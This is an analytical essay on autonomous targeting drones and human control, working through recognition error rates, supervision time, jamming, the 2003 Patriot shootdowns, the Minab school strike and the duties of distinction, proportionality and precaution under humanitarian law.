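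Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. A drone with such targeting may have harmed civilians earlier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* states that Russia kept using the V2U, an earlier drone that probably selected its own targets, "despite resulting civilian casualties".

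### Target or aim point

Accounts of the strike differ on what the operators chose. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they directed the drone to a specific petrol station. Tom's Hardware also reports that they launched it towards the station, and that the software chose only the "final aim point". International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that they sent it to the "general vicinity" of the station. Hindustan Times gives both versions. It first reports that operators launched the drones towards a petrol station, and later that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target.

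If the operators picked this station and the software only picked which part of it to hit, a person selected the target. The objection that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon will strike would then be much weaker, because somebody had chosen the place. Other weapons reportedly work this way; CSIS relays reports that the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, can aim at particular weak points of a vehicle. But if the operators picked only a part of the city, and the drone would have attacked any propane tank it found there, the software selected the target, as it does for the 30 drones in the box.

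To identify the target, we can ask what the drone would have done if the station had had no tanks. If it would have dived at the station anyway, or broken off, the station was the target. If it would have flown on to a tank behind a restaurant, the target was a type of object. The code might settle this by limiting how far the drone could search. A limit of 50 metres around the station would leave little else to hit, while a limit of 1 kilometre would cover an area 400 times as large, with many homes in it. None of the accounts gives such a limit.

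In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, Beskrestnov said that these drones fly along a route to a designated point and then find the required target, which fits either version. More of the accounts support the version in which the station was chosen, but nearly all of them retell the same investigation, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### The machine's error and the senders' choice

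In either version, the crash into the apartment building was the machine's error. The error was in how the drone flew, since nothing in the accounts suggests that the software mistook one kind of object for another. Even perfect object recognition might not have prevented the crash.

People chose the petrol station, or at least the type of object to attack. If the drone had cleared the building, it would have dived at propane tanks with people sheltering nearby, and it might have killed more of them. Choosing petrol stations as targets doesn't seem to have depended on AI. The regional governor said on 6 July that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning, according to УНН's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026), a Ukrainian agency report. More than a year earlier, an FPV drone, which a pilot steers through its camera,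 had hit the gas module of a station in the city, as Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025) reported.

The strike therefore missed its intended target, but that is not its main problem. Investigators who looked only at the software would find a fault in how the drone steered around buildings. Engineers could correct it, and the next drone would reach the tanks.

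### Base rates in the box

Recognition matters much more for the 30 drones, because their software has to sort 500 vehicles. The earlier figures for the box assumed that the software finds every military vehicle, but real software also misses some. A commander therefore needs to know both the detection rate, which is the share of military vehicles that the software flags as military, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake.

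Suppose the detection rate is 95 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, and 20 of the 500 vehicles are military. The software flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles and 2 per cent of the 480 civilian vehicles, or about 10. The 30 drones are enough to strike all of the roughly 29 flagged vehicles, and about a third of the strikes hit civilian vehicles.

If *N* is the number of vehicles, *M* the number of military ones, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

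share of strikes that are wrong = *f*(*N* − *M*) / [*dM* + *f*(*N* − *M*)]

The top line is the number of civilian vehicles the software flags, and the bottom line is the total number of vehicles it flags. The table gives the result of using the same software on four mixes of vehicles.

| Military vehicles among 500 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of strikes that are wrong |
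|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 456 | 0.4 | under 0.1% |
| 250 | 237.5 | 5 | 2% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.6 | 34% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.9 | 68% |

The share of a drone's strikes that go wrong depends on the mix of vehicles it encounters, so a drone that is "95 per cent accurate" gets about 1 strike in 20 wrong only for a particular mix. When military vehicles are rare enough, even a small false-alarm rate applies to so many civilian vehicles that the mistakes outnumber the correct identifications. Statisticians call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy, which is familiar from medical tests for rare diseases.

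Improving the detection rate would barely help, because 32 per cent of strikes would still be wrong even if the software found all 20 military vehicles. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. To keep wrong strikes to 1 in 20, the software could flag only one of the 480 civilian vehicles, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. With 5 military vehicles in the box, the rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent, 40 times lower than in the example. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.2 per cent, testers would have to show the software at least 1,500 civilian vehicles, even if it raised no false alarms, and the result would apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test.

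The formula gives averages and makes several assumptions:

- The software judges each vehicle once.
- The two rates are the same for every vehicle of a kind, so a delivery van is no more likely than a hatchback to pass for an army truck.
- The drones pick at random among the flagged vehicles, and each drone hits the vehicle it picks.
- The rates measured in testing still hold in the box.

The assumption that the software checks each vehicle only once understates how many civilian vehicles it would flag, because a searching drone may see the same car many times from different angles. If the software judged each civilian vehicle ten times, with independent errors, it would flag 18 per cent of them at least once. Successive pictures of one car look much alike, so the errors would not be independent, and the true figure would lie between 2 and 18 per cent. Developers could reduce the problem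 by requiring several matches before an attack, but the drones would then miss more military vehicles.

If the commander knows of a stretch of road where nearly all the traffic is military, using the drones there would cut the errors more than any likely improvement in the software.

### Weather, camouflage and decoys

The weakest assumption is that test results still hold in battle. Recognition software learns from example images and can fail on scenes unlike them. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) use the term "brittleness" for a rapid decline in performance outside the training conditions. A change that looks irrelevant to a person can cause this decline.

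They describe how testing itself can produce the problem. Developers might train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. If the developers adjust it after each failed trial, it may end up working very well in those places but worse than before in the tropics, even though its original training data included them. A commander may not notice, because nobody can fully inspect how the software decides. Their other example, a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, is also hypothetical and includes no measured error rates.

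Under this formula, even moderate changes in conditions could greatly raise the share of strikes that are wrong. If fog tripled the false-alarm rate to 6 per cent, with 20 military vehicles in the box, 60 per cent of strikes would be wrong. Camouflage also raises the share, because the software detects fewer military vehicles but flags just as many civilian ones. If the enemy hides its vehicles under nets and the detection rate falls to 50 per cent, the software flags 10 military vehicles and the same 10 or so civilian ones, so about half of all strikes hit civilian vehicles.

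Decoys mostly waste drones. If the enemy added 30 dummy tanks as convincing as real ones, the 30 drones would on average hit 15 dummies, 10 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. That is about half as many military vehicles as before. The drones would also hit fewer civilian vehicles, but only because half of the drones would be used up on dummies.

Errors caused by altered images are harder to foresee. A painted pattern can make software misread an object that a person would recognise at once. Computer scientists call this kind of altered input an adversarial example. An army could use such a pattern to hide a tank. In principle, it could also make buses look like tanks to an enemy's weapons and then publicise the resulting strikes.

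People in Zaporizhzhia have already tried to confuse recognition software. Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defences include about 390 kilometres of netting, along with plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise them will still come down somewhere. The fallback its developers chose determines whether it then dives at the station, looks for another kind of object or crashes when its battery runs out.

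Software makers try to keep up with changing conditions by retraining their recognition software. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a system from the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt that lets a unit retrain its software on images from its own drones. This could help with a new season or camouflage pattern, provided the drones bring or send the images back, which a one-way drone without a radio link can't do. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, stated that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets and to retrain them for new environments. The Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that the claim about identifying targets is out of date, but the drones probably still need retraining.

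Some relevant facts never appear in an image of the target, such as a tank crew's decision to surrender or the prisoners inside an army truck. A tester would count a strike on either vehicle as a correct identification, so even software with no false alarms would make such strikes. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who teach political theory and law, argue in Asia Times that training data is almost always insufficient for human situations that change. They add that technical accuracy is not the same as lawfulness, because the law also requires a context-specific judgment that weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage.

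### Measured performance

Most published figures on how well these drones work come from armies that use them or companies that sell them. The figures mainly concern terminal guidance, in which a person has already chosen the target.

Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. This is a count, so if Ukraine also launched ten times as many such drones, each one was no more likely to hit than before. In tests that month, the ministry required each drone to detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and to hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. This is a demanding test of tracking, but it does not require the drone to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

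The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its $150 guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. This is hard to interpret without the original hit rate, and a fivefold rise is possible only if at most one drone in five hit its target before. The claim is plausible where jamming brings down most ordinary drones. However, the hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the chosen target, which would correspond to neither *d* nor *f* in the formula.

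Sellers may also overstate what software did. ZALA Aero has credited its Lancet drone with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a human-controlled aircraft. If observers can't agree on whether software was steering, nobody can attribute the hit or miss to it.

The Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia have produced even less usable data. Ukrainian officials told the Times that some of the AI drones exploded and others failed to detonate, but didn't say how many found the kind of object they were searching for. Russia may not know either, because a drone without a radio link can't report what it selected or hit. Its developers would have to learn the result from another aircraft or from Ukrainian news. Ukraine has been testing its own autonomous system against fuel storage and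 military equipment in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, and has reported no deaths from those attacks.

None of these figures gives a false-alarm rate for vehicles in a mixed area, so a commander using the formula would have to guess that rate, the formula's most important input.

### The comparison with human error

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that pilots and gunners make mistakes too, and that a machine only has to do better than they do. This is a serious argument, because a tired drone pilot looking at a flickering picture may well misjudge a truck. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot's drone can come down anywhere, while software might still guide it to the intended vehicle. Developers claim, according to International Business Times, that self-targeting drones can recognise objects more precisely than a remote pilot can in battle.

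The outlets that report this claim give no human error rate for comparison, and one cannot be calculated from the available records of human strikes. ISW used statements by Ukrainian officials to compile confirmed FPV strikes on civilian targets from August to December 2025. The dataset includes only strikes on civilians, so it can't be used to calculate their share of all FPV strikes. It also doesn't show whether a pilot misjudged the target or meant to hit it.

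Many drone pilots who hit civilians probably meant to. Human Rights Watch documented an attack in which a drone followed a woman on a bicycle for nearly 300 metres, then dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. In videos from the drone's camera, which Human Rights Watch verified, she swerves as the drone pursues her. The pilot is very unlikely to have mistaken her for a military vehicle. Attacks like this suggest that having a human in the loop does not by itself protect civilians, but they can't serve as a baseline for recognition errors. More accurate software would help an army that wants to attack civilians do so.

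A fair comparison would exclude deliberate attacks from both counts. It would give pilots and software the same box, the same mix of vehicles and the same weather, with the jamming that pilots face in practice, and count the military vehicles that each missed. Suppose the pilots detect 80 per cent of military vehicles and have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 20 military vehicles in the box, they would hit 16 of them and about 5 civilian vehicles, while the software would hit 19 and about 10. The software would destroy more military vehicles, but it would hit 0.5 civilian vehicles for each one destroyed, compared with 0.3 for the pilots.

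The trial should include unusual conditions, such as low sunlight, and report the worst results separately, because thirty copies of one program can all fail together, while thirty pilots with different habits are unlikely to. It should also include a few crews that surrender, since a pilot might see a white flag and hold fire.

Such a trial would be large but possible. Testers would have to show each side about 2,300 civilian vehicles to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. They could film most of these vehicles on ordinary roads. Realistic examples of surrender would be much harder to collect, and a trial that left them out would favour the software.

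## Can people still supervise and stop the attack?

A supervisor who sees a white flag can save a tank crew only if there is time to call off the attack. A drone that locks on to the tank from 500 metres away and flies at 30 metres a second will strike after about 17 seconds. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to study the picture and decide, about 7 seconds remain for the abort command to take effect.

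If three drones lock on at the same moment, the supervisor can veto only the first strike. The second check would end after 20 seconds, when all three drones had already hit something. If *d* is the distance at lock-on, *v* the drone's speed and *c* the time one check takes, then:

simultaneous locks one person can check = *d* / (*v* × *c*), rounded down

For one person to check three drones, the drones would have to lock on from 900 metres away. For one person to check all 30, the distance would have to be 9 kilometres, and it would be hard to tell a truck from a bus that far away with a small camera. The army could add supervisors instead, but it would then lose much of the staff savings that make autonomous drones attractive.

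The supervisor's job is far easier if the drones lock on at different times. If the 30 drones locked on at random moments during the hour, on average fewer than one would strike unchecked, because two locks would rarely happen within about three seconds of each other. If they all locked on within the same minute, the supervisor could finish at most seven checks. Armies want swarms partly because many drones can arrive together. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, according to Hindustan Times, although nobody has independently verified the claim. That soldier would need 33 minutes to check 200 targets at 10 seconds each.

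With a person on the loop, the two unchecked drones strike anyway, because the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. If a person is in the loop instead, the drones break off or keep circling, so the army loses two strikes to the delay but does not endanger two vehicles that nobody has examined.

### How jamming rewards weapons without a link

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so the supervisor loses the drone's video and the drone cannot receive an abort command. Hindustan Times reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

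This gives a commander a strong reason to choose a weapon that goes ahead with an attack when it receives no signal. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 18 of the 30 drones before they find anything. If each strike needs approval, at most 12 drones can attack. If the drones can attack without a link and 80 per cent of them find a matching vehicle, 24 can. The commander doubles the number of strikes by giving up the ability to stop them, and some of the additional strikes may hit civilian vehicles. A drone that never uses a radio also doesn't reveal where its operator is. The drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in July were of this kind.

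Jamming gives armies a reason to avoid ordinary radio links, but it doesn't necessarily force them to give up human supervision. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, as well as mesh networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. A cable carries an abort command as reliably as video, though it limits the drone's range and can snag.

Terminal guidance is a partial solution, since a person chooses the target while the link still works. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence companies, ran what they described as the first large test of such guidance against moving ground targets. The test required a lock-on from at least 500 metres. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each of seven companies had up to three attempts to score two hits. Six passed, and the ministry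 recommended their products for purchase.

The test is weak evidence of reliability because it included so few attempts. Drones that miss a quarter of their targets would pass about 84 per cent of the time, which is close to the result of six passes out of seven.

The reported rules reward hits but don't test whether an attack can be stopped. The ministry emphasises that a human decides whether to use the guidance, but a bus could still pull up beside the target during the last 17 seconds. The testers could have sent an abort command after lock-on in some randomly chosen flights, with and without jamming, and failed any drone that received the command but continued its attack. This would have shown buyers whether the pilot could still intervene while the software was steering.

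The ability to recall a weapon matters less for some targets, such as the Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone with no crew who could surrender. Ukraine's interceptor drones finish the pursuit alone once an operator has chosen the incoming drone. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* reports the defence minister's claim that one such system automates 95 per cent of the work of shooting down a Shahed. Falling debris can still kill people, but the operator knows much more about what the interceptor will hit than the commander of 30 drones searching a road does. An air-defence system becomes much more dangerous when friendly aircraft share the sky with the missiles it is meant to shoot down.

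### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles covered types from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado happened to meet the criteria as it descended towards its airfield.

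The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, possibly because of a power failure on the Tornado. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.

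The crew could have held fire, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew were in the loop and had three or four times as long to decide as the supervisor of a drone that locks on from 500 metres, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check.

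On 2 April a Patriot system shot down another aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of the Patriot's performance. It described crews' operation of the system as largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and 60 Patriot units were in the region. If every unit could have observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes.

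The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The operators needed narrower criteria for what counted as a missile, a working link to other units and training in how to recognise a false alarm. A second button for confirming a launch would have done little to protect the Tornado's crew.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, mentioned the Patriot cases in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He pointed out that armed forces have had automated air defences for decades but have not used the automated modes widely in war. So the small number of known accidents is weak evidence that these modes are safe.

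### How readily people accept a machine's answer

The Patriot crew's trust in their system is an example of automation bias, but one accident can't show how common the bias is. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and the researcher Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers varied how they described the adviser.

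People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system's advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also made a difference. The results suggest that a short introduction to a weapon's software might increase a crew's trust in it without helping them notice its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment can't show how often a trained crew would make the same error.

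In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images and asked them to decide whether each showed enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was deliberately worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

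Deferring to a machine can make a person less accurate than they would be alone. Suppose a person choosing between two answers is right 70 per cent of the time, and a machine picks at random. Their answers will differ half the time. If the person switches to the machine's answer in two out of three of those cases, their accuracy falls to about 57 per cent. Real recognition software is much better than a coin toss, so following it will often improve the result. Deferring does harm mainly when the software is wrong, which is when an army relies on the supervisor.

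People can also reject a machine's output when they have a reason that doesn't depend on the machine. Rodriguez gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported in 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and he correctly treated the report as false. A drone's supervisor may have no such outside knowledge, especially if their only view of the target comes from the drone's own camera and the software has drawn a box around the vehicle.

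### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. This is the school that American records listed as a military facility. A Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to a location people have chosen, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

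The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026) gives one of the first accounts of the Pentagon's internal investigation. It cites officials who took part and spoke anonymously; the Pentagon has not released its findings. The officials said the site went through the usual sequence of reviews before the attack. These reviews have traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews.

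The information these people received was years out of date. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances had been built by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in 2019. The analyst's software was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the same building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

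Commanders were also in a hurry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with the Maven Smart System, much of that work took several minutes. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps people choose and coordinate strikes. The officials said some people at Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why those people expected this.

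Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and told the Los Angeles Times that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. After the strike, it added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that some staff had been relying on a check that the software did not yet perform, or did not perform well.

The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for risks to civilians. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. If each review took an hour, one person would need 125 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need more than 12. Even the full team would have had to focus on the targets most likely to be mistakes. A building next to a military compound, separated from it by a wall that older pictures did not show, would have been a good one to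 check. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have been enough.

Several former officials blamed people, telling Semafor that staff had given Maven outdated data, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, also thought the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given. This is compatible with the finding about overreliance, in that some people entered the wrong information and others relied on the software to detect the error.

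The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were also examining the agency that supplies satellite images of potential targets. In July an official told CNN, in a story carried by the Californian television station KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The accounts broadly agree about the old data, but Maven's contribution is less certain. By October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

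Less than two weeks after the strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. Humans may well have made those decisions at Minab, but nobody involved in the launch seems to have known there was a reason to stop the missiles.

### Opposing systems and "flash war"

A supervisor has even less time to understand what is happening if the enemy's weapons are also reacting. Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before commanders can intervene. *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (Kania, 2017) lists unanticipated interactions between adversaries' systems among the risks of autonomous weapons.

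Suppose one army's drone attacks another army by mistake, and each side's software answers every incoming drone with two of its own. With five seconds between replies, the tenth reply would come in less than a minute and consist of 1,024 drones. The software on both sides could work exactly as instructed and still produce a battle that neither commander had ordered. If each side instead sent an average of one drone for every two incoming, the exchange would fade out after about two drones in total. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when each reply is at least as large as the attack that provoked it.

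Scharre compares this to the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused in financial markets. The best-known happened on 6 May 2010, after a large investor used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

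War looks worse than trading in two respects. An exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but no authority can halt both armies. Officials also cancelled many of the trades made at extreme prices that afternoon, whereas deaths in war are irreversible.

In other respects war is slower than automated trading. A trading program can place an order in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, but a drone flying at 30 metres a second needs more than five minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and the army loses it when it strikes. Ten exchanges over that distance would take nearly an hour and soon use up most stocks of drones. Commanders might still fail to stop the fighting, but the drones' speed would not be the main reason. Speed is a greater danger where opposing weapons are already close together, or in cyber operations, where no weapon has to cross a battlefield. Kania points out that the Pentagon's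 original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not apply to autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

The argument rests largely on analogy, since no public record describes a war that escalated in this way. Scharre himself expects that warfare will take several decades to become too fast for humans. When he gave the interview in October 2025, people still controlled most drones in Ukraine remotely.

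Kania suggested that major powers explore "circuit breakers", fail-safe measures that would let them calm a situation after an unintended attack. Scharre doubts that there is a good way to call a timeout in war. An army could at least limit its own responses, for example by letting its software shoot down incoming drones automatically but requiring a person's permission to attack the place they came from. Under that rule, the mistaken drone in the example would lead to one interception and a message to a commander. But an army may drop the rule if it believes the enemy has no equivalent. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions.

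### Safeguards that work without a link

When jamming cuts the abort link, people have to rely on limits they set before launch. The 30 drones won't resist these limits, but faults and enemy interference can still make the limits fail.

Many devices set their clocks by satellite, so false satellite signals can corrupt the time limit as well as the boundary. If both limits run on the same computer, a single crash could disable both. If each limit fails once in 100 flights and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 flights, but if they share a cause, both could fail close to once in 100. A separate timer that cuts power to the motor and disarms the warhead would be a real second safeguard.

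Limited endurance is harder to defeat, since no software error can add energy to a battery. At 30 metres a second, a drone with an hour's charge can fly 108 kilometres. With 20 minutes' charge it can fly 36 kilometres, which reduces the area it could reach to a ninth. That area may still be far larger than the box and include several towns. A drone that runs out of charge is also still dangerous, because it comes down somewhere with its warhead on board.

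Self-destruction destroys the warhead but can endanger people below if it happens above a street. Disarming the warhead is usually safer for them, although it leaves explosives on the ground and may let the enemy recover the drone and study it. Both mechanisms sometimes fail. If 6 of the 30 drones find no target and 1 in 10 of those fails to self-destruct, a hundred such attacks will leave about 60 live warheads on the ground.

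States have previously accepted rules that require weapons to become harmless after a set time. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines prohibits floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The 1996 landmine rules, part of the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, require at least 90 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates any that remain, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A similar standard for drones would be fairly easy to test, because inspectors would not need to understand the recognition software.

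None of these limits helps the people inside the box during the attack. If the 30 strikes are evenly spaced over the hour and a column of buses enters after ten minutes, about 25 drones are still searching, and a commander with no link to them cannot stop them before the hour ends.

A commander could keep more control by launching the drones in six batches of five, with a reconnaissance aircraft checking the results before each new launch. In the earlier example, low sunlight confuses every drone in 1 attack out of 100, and all 30 hit civilian vehicles. If the commander saw that the first five drones had hit civilian vehicles and launched no more, the average number of civilian vehicles hit per attack would fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The attack would take longer, and the enemy would have time to hide or drive away after the first batch.

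## Does a lawful order make the attack lawful, and who answers for it?

Launching the drones in batches would also help the commander obey the law. An order that was lawful when it was given can lead to an unlawful strike half an hour later, because the attackers' legal duties continue after launch.

### Three duties in an attack

Attackers' three main duties under international humanitarian law are distinction, proportionality and precaution. The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest treaty text on these duties. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The United States nevertheless accepts the three duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

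Under the duty of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always qualifies. A farmer's lorry may qualify while it carries ammunition, but not once it goes back to carrying vegetables. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one.

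The protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a town as a single target. The drones attack vehicles one at a time, so using them is easier to defend legally than shelling the whole box. But if only 20 of the 500 vehicles are military and about a third of the strikes will hit civilian ones, it is hard to argue that the commander is directing the attack at military objectives.

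The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military target, if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the expected harm and the expected advantage can change after the order is given. If the brigade no longer needs the road, destroying the fuel truck by the bridge brings little advantage but endangers people on the bridge just as much.

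The duty of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify targets and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must also select the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose 60 of the 300 military vehicles in the box are close to civilians. If the 30 drones select targets at random, they will hit 6 of those 60 on average, even though there are enough targets among the other 240.

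### What can change between the order and the strike

During the hour, civilians can drive into the box, and soldiers can surrender or be wounded. The protocol protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they do not fight or try to escape. Lawyers call these soldiers *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Attackers must spare any soldier whom they recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat*.

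Whether a surrender could have been recognised is better judged by what an attacker using the available means of observation would have seen than by what anyone actually saw. Otherwise, an army could argue that nobody could have recognised the surrender because nobody was watching, which would reward it for not looking.

A tank is still a military objective after its crew leaves, so striking it while the crew stands 100 metres away may be lawful. If the crew is still inside and waving a white flag, a strike would kill people who have surrendered. A drone that only compares shapes treats both cases alike. The proportionality rule gives the crew little protection, because its text covers only harm to civilians.

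A mistaken strike is not always illegal, because its legality depends partly on what the attackers expected and could feasibly have found out. If a bus appears two seconds before impact, even careful attackers may be unable to avoid hitting it. But if a supervisor sees the bus in time to stop the attack and lets it continue, the strike may be unlawful even though the original order was lawful.

Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that civilian harm would be excessive. The article assigns the duty to verify targets to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify who must cancel or suspend one. That duty can therefore reasonably apply to anyone able to stop the attack, including a pilot or supervisor.

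It is less clear how the users of a drone without a link could comply. On a narrow reading, they never break the rule, because no change in the target becomes apparent to them. But a commander could then escape the duty by removing the antenna. More plausibly, the duty to choose suitable weapons applies before launch. If a fibre-optic cable would have reached the box, sending drones that nobody could recall might violate that duty. If distance and jamming ruled out any link, the commander would have a better defence, but would still have to consider whether to attack at all.

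Software could meet part of the duty by breaking off an attack when it detects a white flag or a red cross near the target. The enemy might then put a white flag beside every tank. The protocol prohibits this deliberate misuse of the flag of truce, but the drone could not distinguish a false surrender from a real one. An army that had too many attacks broken off this way would be tempted to remove the safeguard.

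### Meeting the duty at launch

Some defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander can meet the duty in advance by limiting the area, the time and the target profile. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, quoted in Elliot Winter's JURIST article *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, finds nothing in humanitarian law that necessarily rules out "a degree of reliance on machines". The 30 drones could meet some of the conditions that the chair of the Geneva treaty talks listed in April 2026, such as a defined perimeter, but jamming might prevent timely deactivation. Winter wants a stricter rule requiring people to supervise the weapon throughout and be able to intervene.

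Limits set at launch work less well when the situation changes quickly. Suppose a commander confirms that a box contains no civilians, and that civilian vehicles enter at random, one every 20 minutes on average. The chance that none enters is about 95 per cent during a one-minute attack, 61 per cent during ten minutes and 5 per cent during an hour. On a desert road with one civilian vehicle a day, the chance for a full hour is about 96 per cent, roughly the same as for one minute on the busier road.

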